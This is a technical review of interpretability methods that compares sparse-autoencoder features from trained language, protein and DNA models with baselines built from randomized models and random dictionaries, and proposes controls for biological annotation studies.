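An embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer. In the first four versions, a token gets the same embedding every time it occurs. In the control, two occurrences of "the" start from unrelated vectors, so the activations carry no usable information about which words are in the text.

The two re-randomized versions keep the scale of the trained weights, while the step-0 version has the scale the developers initialized it with. This difference seems to matter, because the re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, most visibly in the total size of the latents' activations in the larger models. A freshly initialized model may therefore be too easy a baseline. Shuffling weights within each matrix, as Simon and Zou did, also keeps their scale.

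Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions (262,144 latents for the largest model), with 32 active per token. They covered every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest, and trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text.

### How the fuzzing test scores an explanation

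In the first step of scoring, Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, reads passages where a latent is highly active and writes a short explanation of what they have in common.

In a test called fuzzing, the same model then receives passages with some tokens marked. The marked tokens are ones where the latent is active in some passages and ones where it is zero in others. Using only the explanation, the model judges which passages are marked correctly. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called detection, the passages have no marks and the model judges whether each one contains a token that activates the latent.

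If a latent is active only on the word "small", the explanation "the word 'small'" is enough to classify every passage correctly. A latent that responds to polite refusals is harder to describe and to recognize from a description, so it will usually score lower. The test measures how easy a latent is to describe, which is useful, but it favours simple latents.

### How close the scores were

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. On the smallest model, the randomized versions scored relatively low, and their gap with the trained version narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In models with up to 410 million parameters, scores fell in the later layers, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

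Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rise with model size because each latent in a larger SAE can represent something more specific. The SAE sizes are consistent with this. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs on the 70-million-parameter model have 32,768 latents, too few for one per token, while those on the largest model have five times as many latents as tokens. But when they varied the SAE on the 160-million-parameter model from 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions, or about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, the scores barely changed.

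The model's width may matter more. Two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096, so the vectors of different tokens are further apart in the wider model and easier for an SAE to separate.

The randomized versions scored well with real input and meaningless weights, while the control scored poorly with learned weights and meaningless input. A good score therefore requires consistent information about the text, but apparently very little learning. The control's low score also rules out the simplest objection to the test, that it gives everything a high score.

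The score is also only loosely tied to how accurately an SAE reconstructs the model's activations. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAEs, but their latents scored about as well.

The experiment's main weakness is that it sampled only 100 latents per SAE. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so the experiment could miss small differences but not one of 0.1. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the experiment with a billion training tokens, and they ran five random seeds on the smallest model. But they used only one family of models and one explainer. A stronger explainer might raise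 the trained model's scores by doing better on complex latents, since the simplest latents have little room to improve.

### What the latents respond to

Heap and colleagues expected the latents to differ in kind even where the scores agreed. To check, they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. Take the passages where the latent is most active, and let $p_v$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$. The token entropy is

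$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v .$$

A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms.

In the trained models, entropy rises with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it tends to be lower, and the latents do not become more complex in later layers. For example, one latent in layer 28 of the largest model, with random weights and learned embeddings, is active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, which have nothing else in common. In layer 20 of the fully re-randomized version, a latent responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

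The explainer also makes mistakes in these examples. It described the "lat" latent as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts, missing a pattern that a reader would easily spot. An average score therefore depends on both the simplicity of the latents and the skill of the explainer.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because the control's latents respond to arbitrary collections of tokens and so also have consistently high entropy. Entropy is useful when combined with the fuzzing score, and Heap and colleagues plotted the two against each other for individual latents of the largest model. In the randomized versions, the more tokens a latent responded to, the less accurate its explanation was. The trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. For instance, a layer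 8 latent that the explainer linked to economic development was active on both "Development" and "Authority".

The average score does not show this group of latents. Suppose half of a trained model's latents detect single words, half detect topics, and all of them are easy to describe. The average is then the same as for a randomized model with latents that detect only single words.

### Why random weights leave something to find

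An SAE needs activations that it can reconstruct from a few directions at a time. A random network could produce them either by preserving such structure already in the input or by creating it.

The argument for preservation is simple when the network is a single matrix. Suppose each input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of features with only a few large entries, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

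$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The list $z$ has not changed, so the features are exactly as sparse as before. They now point along the columns of $WD$, and an SAE can be used to look for them there. This argument does not cover networks with nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested such networks on artificial data.

One experiment started with three sparse features compressed into two dimensions. When plotted, the data form arms, one for each feature. After the data passed through a small random network with a ReLU, the arms were still visible and fewer points lay between them, which suggests that the network both preserved and sharpened the structure.

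In a larger test, Heap and colleagues generated 10,000 examples from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. An SAE trained on these inputs with a suitable sparsity penalty recovered the true directions almost perfectly. The true directions are not available after the inputs pass through a random network, so they instead measured how much of the variance an SAE could explain at a given level of sparsity. They compared this with results on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the data.

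Before passing through the random network, the structured data were much easier to code sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small because the network had made the noise look nearly as sparse as the structured data, which supports the second explanation. The same happened with GloVe word vectors, a standard set of numerical representations of words. They were initially easier to code sparsely than noise by a smaller margin, and a random network made both easier to code.

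Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters more. The control suggests that preservation matters more for interpretability scores. If sparsity alone were enough, latents from noise passed through many layers of a network should have scored decently, but they did not. The comparison isn't exact, because the control has trained weights and the artificial test has random ones. Still, a latent that an explainer can describe in terms of words has to carry information about words, and a random network can only get that information from its input. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a trace of the original embedding can survive to the end.

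### Experiments where training made a clear difference

A 2023 experiment had mixed results when it compared a trained one-layer transformer with a randomized version, made by shuffling the values within each weight matrix. Human raters favoured the trained model's latents, but when a language model predicted activations from written explanations, the randomized model's latents had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as a case where automated scores did separate a trained model from a randomized one.

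The randomized model's latents fell into two groups: detectors of a single token, which were very easy to predict, and latents with no clear meaning. Outside the single-token group, the trained model's latents scored higher. They also did better on a test of which tokens a latent makes more likely to come next, with a median accuracy of 0.74 against 0.5 (chance) for the randomized model. The one-layer experiment is an early example of the same problem, which can be avoided by excluding single-token latents or by testing how latents affect the next token.

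Board games give a much larger gap. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on written records of chess games and the other on records of Othello games. The models are given only lists of moves, never the board. The moves determine the board, so correct labels such as "there is a knight on f3" are available for every position.

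The first measure, coverage, resembles how protein studies match annotations. For each label, it takes the best F1 that any latent reaches at any of ten cut-offs, then averages over labels. The second measure, reconstruction, uses only latents that predict some label with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games, and tests how well those latents together recover the full board in 1,000 other games. The figures below are each method's best results.

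| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Common labels inflate coverage in Othello. Discs fill about half the board on average over a full game, so each of the 128 labels is true in about a quarter of positions. A latent that was always active would average an F1 of about 0.4. The 768 chess labels are much rarer, since at most 32 pieces are on the board, and the same latent would average less than 0.1. Reconstruction avoids this problem by requiring high precision, and the untrained models scored almost zero on it in both games.

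Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They argue that meaningful concepts in language are rare and line up with the sparse structure of the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. The scoring probably matters at least as much. A latent can get a high fuzzing score whatever it responds to, even if that is only the token "lat". Karvonen and colleagues fixed the labels in advance, and a single token seldom determines whether a label is true. In Othello, a token gives the square of the latest move. A detector for that token is active once per game, while the label "black disc on this square" can be true for dozens of moves and can change when the opponent flips the disc. A latent can track that label only if the model combines information from many moves.

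Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, also fixed the labels in advance, but used raw dimensions instead of SAE features. They ran each token in the vocabulary through a model separately and recorded only whether each dimension was positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, they looked for the dimension whose sign best separated the concept's tokens from all others. The score is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, with 0.75 as the threshold for detection.

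The same search on three models with random weights found no detectable concepts in two of them and 11 in the third, Mistral 7B. The average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. The untrained scores are about what chance produces when the best of several thousand dimensions is picked. For random sets of tokens in the trained models, the best dimension scored no higher than about 0.63 to 0.65 in 95 percent of cases. An unsupervised search found tens of thousands of concepts or more in trained models. In a small trial on the three untrained models, it found only one, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

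Nalagatla and colleagues contrast this with the SAE results and conclude that the structure they found requires training. Their control is fairly narrow because it uses one random seed and tokens without context. It also drops the SAE and uses a different score from the SAE experiment, and the change of score alone could explain the result. "Cat" and "horse" have unrelated vectors in an untrained model, so a search for one dimension that covers both will fail, while a detector for "cat" alone would get a perfect score in a fuzzing test.

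### Whether the same latents come back

Another check, which needs no labels or explanations, is to train a second SAE from a different random start. If the first SAE found something definite in the model, the second should find it too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the starting values. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.04, so a match is practically impossible by chance.

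Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. When they repeated the SAE training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and unstable latents dominated, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. But explanations of the random model's latents could still reach high detection scores.

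Those detection scores may be inflated. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test with 14 passages per latent: 2 where it is most active, 10 drawn with a preference for high activation and 2 drawn at random. If the latent is active in all 12 of the non-random passages, a judge who always answers "active" is right at least 86 percent of the time without reading the explanation. A measure that weights active and inactive passages equally, such as AUC, avoids this problem.

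The collapse is slightly puzzling given the single-token latents in randomized Pythia models. A token has a fixed embedding even in a random model, so one would expect the latent that detects it to reappear in every SAE. One possible reason is that these SAEs have only 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different runs may combine different tokens. Training a larger SAE on the same random model would test this.

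Stability also depends heavily on the SAE. On a trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the share of unstable latents in layer 7 rose from 6 percent with 16,384 latents to 47 percent with 65,536. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the type that Simon and Zou used, had almost no unstable latents on GPT-2, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. A stability figure is therefore informative about a model only when compared with the figure for its randomized copy, using the same SAE settings.

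In the trained GPT-2, unstable latents lay in nearly the same region of activation space from run to run, though the SAEs divided that region differently each time, so these latents are not simply noise. But they tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

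### What carries over to biology

An average interpretability score can reflect the input more than the model, so a biological study that reports one also needs the score for an untrained or shuffled-weight model. For example, Simon and Zou report a median correlation of 0.72 for Claude's descriptions of ESM-2 features. The shuffled ESM-2 also had features that detect amino acids, and a description like "active on leucine" is easy to write and apply. The shuffled model might score anywhere from far below 0.72 to above it, and until someone measures its score, the 0.72 is not evidence that ESM-2 learned anything.

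Counts of annotation matches are safer when the token doesn't determine the label. Most protein labels resemble the board-game labels in this respect.

Single-cell models are at the other extreme. A gene's pathway membership is fixed, so a latent that responds to a few gene tokens could match a pathway without using any other information about the cell. DNA models with six-letter tokens fall in between, and researchers have tested some of their features against untrained models.

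Token entropy would help show which case applies. For proteins, a latent that detects a single amino acid has an entropy of 0, and one that follows the average composition of proteins has an entropy of about 2.9 nats. For models that read DNA one nucleotide at a time, the maximum is only 1.4 nats, so calculating entropy over short stretches of sequence would make more sense.

The choice of untrained model also matters. Random weights scaled to match the trained ones are a stricter baseline than a fresh initialization. Keeping the learned embeddings is stricter still, because similar tokens can then keep similar vectors, and any remaining advantage of the trained model must come from its layers. These baselines don't test whether the SAE's own training matters, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines by comparing SAEs with random baselines.

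If a trained and an untrained model tie, the score does not distinguish their latents, but the trained model's latents may still be meaningful, because the two sets can score well for different reasons. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs capture nothing extra from trained transformers, and in their plots only the trained model has latents that are both widely active and well explained. Similarly, a zinc-finger latent in a trained protein model could still be real if a shuffled copy of the model had the same average score. Looking for that particular latent in the shuffled copy would be the way to find out.

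## Sparse autoencoders with random directions

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained its SAEs as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026, later revised), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained model and fixed part of the SAE at random values. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is poor evidence that the SAE's learned directions correspond to anything in the model.

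### Recovering known features

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, the same numbers they used to make the data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder column.

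In the first version of the test, all features were equally common, and the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types, Matryoshka, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. A JumpReLU SAE learns an activation threshold for each latent, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of for each token. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a column with a cosine above 0.8.

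The second version is closer to real data because its feature frequencies have a long tail. The most common features appear in about 1 in 16 vectors and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

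Recovery looks better if we weight features by how often they occur. With these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the rare features, which matters for biology because many annotations are rare.

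The artificial problem may be harder than the real one in one way, since it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs in the main experiments on real models use 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features should be harder to recover because they are correlated. They repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest column was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

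### Three partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues restricted either the encoder vectors, which determine when latents are active, or the decoder columns, and trained everything else.

| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder columns keep their starting values | When each latent is active, and how strongly |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder columns keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values | The whole encoder, and the decoder within that limit |
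| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors keep their starting values | Activation thresholds and the whole decoder |

If a training step turns a column of the soft-frozen decoder past the limit, the training program moves the column back to the limit.

The starting directions can be drawn uniformly from all directions, or they can be drawn to match the covariance of the model's activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. With the covariance method, more of them point where the activations vary most. The main results use this method for the frozen decoder, so its "random" directions already contain some information about the model.

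The encoder matters more than the decoder for annotation matching, because the analyst scores only the pattern of when a latent is active. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so any match they produce would be at least partly learned. Of the three baselines, the frozen encoder comes closest to testing whether arbitrary directions match annotations.

### Scores on Gemma and Llama

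The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. The SAEs expand the layer's 2,304 dimensions into 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues measured explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

Sparse probing selects the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language. A simple classifier then predicts the concept from that latent alone, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing replaces the values of some latents for one word, such as "Paris", with their values for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in but not its answer about which language is spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts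 stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance start | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform start | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

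The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents per SAE and then predict from each description which of 100 passages activated the latent. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the main text. Some soft-frozen latents responded to fairly abstract concepts, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

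The abstract compares the trained SAE with different baselines on different measures. The 0.87 for interpretability and the 0.73 for causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on sparse probing, and the frozen decoder was 0.17 behind on causal editing.

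The gap in causal editing is larger than it looks because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Such an edit never changes the intended fact but always leaves the other facts alone. One SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, so its training evidently failed, yet it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The frozen decoder on Gemma kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5.

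For the same reason, the causal-editing results on Llama are not very informative. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.53, the soft-frozen decoder 0.52 and the others about 0.49, so even the trained SAE was barely better than doing nothing. The sparse probing results are more informative. The trained SAE scored 0.77, the soft-frozen decoder 0.75, and the frozen encoder and the uniform frozen decoder both 0.71.

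Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the tests probably missed some real differences. I think the baselines come surprisingly close to trained SAEs on several measures but don't match them.

### What a cosine of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder gives the closest results, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a cosine of 0.8 is a strong constraint in a high-dimensional space. They estimate that the chance of any of the 73,728 columns being able to reach a given feature under this constraint is less than 1 in $10^{315}$.

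That estimate is about pointing exactly at the feature, but a column can get a good part of the way there. At the limit, a column has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly at right angles to $r$, so the column can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature it learns. The best of 73,728 completely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen column is therefore better described as a learned direction with a large random component than as a random direction.

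Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, sparse probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. The losses are modest, but even under this limit a column can reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a particular feature.

They chose the soft-frozen baseline partly because ordinary SAEs seem to change little during training. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, when most decoder columns were still close to their starting directions. The final value was 0.86. This supports their view that good reconstruction needs little learning in the decoder, but it doesn't show that the encoder also needs little learning.

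### Learned encoders and small gaps

The frozen decoder is random apart from the covariance, but its encoder is trained. With 32 times as many columns as dimensions, many combinations of columns can approximate a given activation vector, and the encoder can learn to find good ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't claim to have confirmed it. A frozen decoder with a good probing score may therefore have latents that track real concepts, even if their decoder columns mean nothing.

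*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) replaces either the encoder or the decoder of a trained SAE with a random matrix and estimates how many latents affect the language model's output. A random decoder reduced the number from 328 to 225, while a random encoder increased it to 3,040 because nearly every latent was then active. A higher count can therefore result from lower sparsity alone, so a random dictionary needs to be as sparse as the SAE for a fair comparison.

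Small gaps could be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same benchmarks five times on one SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two single runs differed reliably only if their scores were at least 0.035 apart on single-latent probing and 0.016 apart on interpretability. By these figures, the gap of 0.03 in probing could be noise, while the gap of 0.02 to 0.03 in interpretability is probably real. But the thresholds don't account for differences between training runs, and the interpretability test here was slightly different.

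Neither probing score is strong evidence about annotation matches. Like AUC, accuracy on these balanced tasks is less sensitive than F1 to low precision on rare labels, so two SAEs could have nearly equal sparse probing scores and still differ greatly in how many latents reach an F1 of 0.5.

### A random dictionary on clinical-trial text

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, November 2026) made the comparison with expert annotations and a completely random dictionary. Shen used SAE latents from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to help predict clinical trial outcomes. To check whether the SAE was necessary, Shen repeated the analysis with two other sets of features from the same layer.

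The SAE has 65,536 latents. The random dictionary is untrained and has the same number of random directions. Each direction's activation is its dot product with the activation vector, with negative values set to zero. The third set is the 4,096 raw dimensions, also with negative values set to zero. For each token, Shen kept the 24 largest activations for the SAE and the random dictionary and the 2 largest for the raw dimensions, which is roughly the same fraction of each set.

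The annotations come from Chia, a collection of 1,000 trials in which experts labelled the eligibility criteria with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen picked the single best feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. In a second test, Shen used a sparse classifier to choose features for predicting whether a trial would be completed. One language model named each chosen feature, and another used the name to pick out the passages where the feature was active.

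| | SAE | Random dictionary | Raw dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean F1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Features named | 162 | 162 | 92 |
| Names that passed | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that passed a harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |

The attribute test is the more convincing of the two. The SAE and the random dictionary had the same number of candidates, so that number can't explain the difference between the SAE's 58 and the random dictionary's 19. It may partly explain the difference between 19 and the raw dimensions' 5, since the random dictionary has 16 times as many directions as there are raw dimensions. If only the two largest raw dimensions per token counted in this test too, a few dimensions with large values may have kept the others from being counted, which would also lower the raw score.

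The random dictionary may have been a little too weak as a baseline. The SAE's encoder has a learned constant for each latent, which can correct for the average activation, but Shen's random directions have no correction. A random direction that points towards the average will be active on almost everything. Subtracting the average first might have raised the 19 somewhat. Shen also drew only one random dictionary.

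I would put less weight on the naming test, even though the SAE and the random dictionary each had 162 features. The SAE's classifier apparently chose from 1,520 latents whose names had already passed an earlier test, while the random dictionary's classifier chose from 38,115 directions without this filter. Only 16 percent of the SAE's 11,082 named latents passed that earlier test. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 20 percent for random directions because the tests used different passages, but the filter could explain much of the SAE's lead.

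With the same fitting procedure, the SAE predicted only slightly better than the random dictionary, with a balanced accuracy of 64.0 percent against 62.9 percent. The raw dimensions reached 56.9 percent. Similarly, on Gemma, random parts lowered scores only slightly on some overall benchmarks. Shen's attribute test suggests that they can lower scores much more on tests of whether a single feature matches a single annotation.

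Learned directions also outperform random ones at matching biomedical terms. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE activations from Gemma-2-9B to find a term's counterpart in another database. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. The SAE scored 0.89 when matching mouse anatomy terms to human ones, and a random dictionary with the same width and sparsity scored 0.79. They scored 0.82 and 0.69 when matching terms from one disease vocabulary to another. The random dictionary did slightly worse than the model's own activations on both tasks, so having more directions did not help by itself.

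### Testing random directions on Swiss-Prot

I know of no protein, DNA or single-cell study that has scored a random dictionary against biological annotations. The closest precedent comes from computer vision. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used F1 to match SAE latents to labels for bird attributes and everyday objects. It scored an untrained SAE the same way and subtracted that score from the trained SAE's. The untrained score rose steadily as the number of latents increased from 128 to 4,096, on both datasets and both vision models, which confirms that having more latents to choose from inflates match scores. Trained SAEs still scored clearly higher.

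A researcher could do the same for proteins with fairly little compute. They would record the activations of the smallest ESM-2, subtract their average and draw 10,240 random directions in the 320-dimensional space. Each direction's activation would again be its dot product with the activation vector, with negative values set to zero. After keeping only the largest values for each residue, they would apply Simon and Zou's Swiss-Prot scoring unchanged, including the held-out half, and count the distinct concepts. Since nothing needs training, they could easily repeat this with 20 or more dictionaries to see how much the count varies.

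This would help explain why latents covered 143 concepts and raw dimensions only 15. There would be as many random directions as latents, and their activations would also be zero for most residues, so the fixed cut-offs should suit them better than they suit raw dimensions. Any advantage the latents kept would have to come from the directions and thresholds the SAE learned.

Matching the sparsity takes some care when the number of active latents varies between residues. In SAEs of this size, Setlur and colleagues found averages of 335, 252 and 727 active latents per residue in layers 2, 4 and 6. With this many active latents for 320 dimensions, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, which makes the random comparison more valuable. The TopK SAE that Parsan and colleagues trained on the same model is easier to match because it has the same number of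 active latents for every residue, which a random dictionary could copy exactly.

The result will probably depend on how evenly ESM-2's activations spread over the 320 dimensions. If they spread evenly, the best of 10,240 random directions should have a cosine of about 0.21 with a given concept's direction, not much better than the 0.15 for the best of 320 raw dimensions. If they lie mostly in 50 dimensions and the researcher draws directions from those 50, the best cosine rises to about 0.5. The experiment should therefore include both uniform random dictionaries and ones that match the covariance of the activations. I expect even the covariance-matched dictionaries to cover fewer concepts than the 143 for trained latents, but I wouldn't be surprised if they covered several times as many as the 15 for raw dimensions.

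## DNA features compared with untrained models and sequence composition

Studies of DNA models have mostly used untrained models and simple sequence statistics as baselines, rather than random dictionaries. Both comparisons need more care for DNA than for proteins. Token size affects what an untrained DNA model can match. Base composition also varies along the genome, and much of the genome is repetitive, so a latent can match an annotation just by responding to the base composition or repeats around it.

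*Decode-gLM* (2025), a preprint from the University of Oxford, used an untrained model as a baseline. The researchers trained SAEs on several layers and sizes of Nucleotide Transformer and found latents for more than 100 annotations, including the CMV enhancer, a piece of viral DNA that increases the activity of nearby genes. This was unexpected because the training data excluded viral genomes. They traced the signal and found contamination in reference databases. A sequence search for the enhancer would probably have found the contamination too, but only if someone had thought to run one.

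They also trained a second SAE on the original SAE's decoder columns to see whether latents form groups. One of its features related to several HIV annotations. HIV elements tend to occur together in the same sequences, so this feature may reflect co-occurrence more than a general concept of HIV.

### What "probing" a random model could mean

The Oxford researchers conclude from "probing a randomly initialised model" that Nucleotide Transformer learned these features in pretraining. The abstract gives no scores for the random model, and the quoted phrase could describe three different experiments.

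They may have run the existing SAE on the random model's activations. This would be a weak test, because the SAE's encoder was fitted to the trained model and a random model represents the same token with an unrelated vector. The SAE's latents would stop matching annotations even if the random model had a clean direction for every token.

A fairer test is to train a new SAE on the random model and repeat the whole search, as Simon and Zou did with shuffled ESM-2. The new SAE could then find any features present in the random model.

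They may also have fitted a linear probe for each annotation to the activations of both models. A probe uses all dimensions at once, so the random model would be more likely to score well, and a clear lead for the trained model would be more impressive. But that lead would not show that single latents match the annotations only after training.

The preprint's steering experiment provides some separate evidence. Changing an antibiotic-resistance latent moved the model's predictions towards A1408G, a mutation in a ribosomal RNA gene that protects bacteria from aminoglycoside antibiotics. There is no obvious reason for a latent from an untrained model to do this. But a disturbance that merely made the model less certain of the usual A would also raise the probability of G. Steering with random directions of the same strength would distinguish between these explanations.

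### Why the size of a token matters

Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents on untrained language models tend to detect single tokens. The biological annotations these latents can match depend on what a token is. The following argument is based on how the tokenizers work, not on an experimental result.

A latent for a single token detects an amino acid in ESM-2, a base in a DNA model that reads one base at a time, and a specific string of six bases in a model with six-base tokens. If a latent is active on a share $a$ of tokens and an annotation covers a share $p$, the latent's precision can't exceed $p/a$. The table applies this limit to an annotation on 1 percent of tokens, assuming all tokens are equally common.

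| Token | Example | Single-token latent detects | Active on | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One base | HyenaDNA | A base | 25% of tokens | 0.04 |
| One residue | ESM-2 | An amino acid | 5% of tokens | 0.20 |
| Six bases | Nucleotide Transformer | A six-base string | 0.024% of tokens | 1.00 |

Single-base detectors are therefore harmless in a search for rare annotations. Six-base detectors are a bigger concern because many transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes by binding DNA, recognize sites of about that length.

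GATA1, which regulates genes in developing blood cells, binds sites made up of A or T, then GATA, then A or G. AGATAA is one of the four possible strings. Suppose an untrained model has a latent that is active only on the token AGATAA, and an analyst scores it on 6 million random bases, or 1 million tokens. AGATAA should occur about 1,465 times on one strand. Tokens don't overlap, so only one occurrence in six lines up with a token boundary, and the latent is active about 244 times. Its precision is 1, its recall is 1/6 and its F1 is 0.29, too low for a match at the usual threshold of 0.5. For a label that covers all four strings on both strands, the recall would be about 1/48.

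If an analyst instead compared the latent's most active sequences with a database of known motifs, the latent would look like a perfect GATA1 detector, because every one of those sequences contains AGATAA, even though the model is untrained. F1 can also be misleading. If the analyst cuts every test sequence so that the site starts at the same position, on a token boundary, the latent finds every AGATAA site and its F1 rises to 1.

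Deleting the first base of the input is an easy way to detect this problem, because it moves all the later token boundaries. A latent that detects one token will then activate at different sites, while a latent that represents the binding site should stay active on the same stretch of DNA. Nucleotide Transformer can process the shifted sequence because it uses single-base tokens at the edges of a sequence, as *Prediction of soil probiotics based on foundation model representation enhancement* describes.

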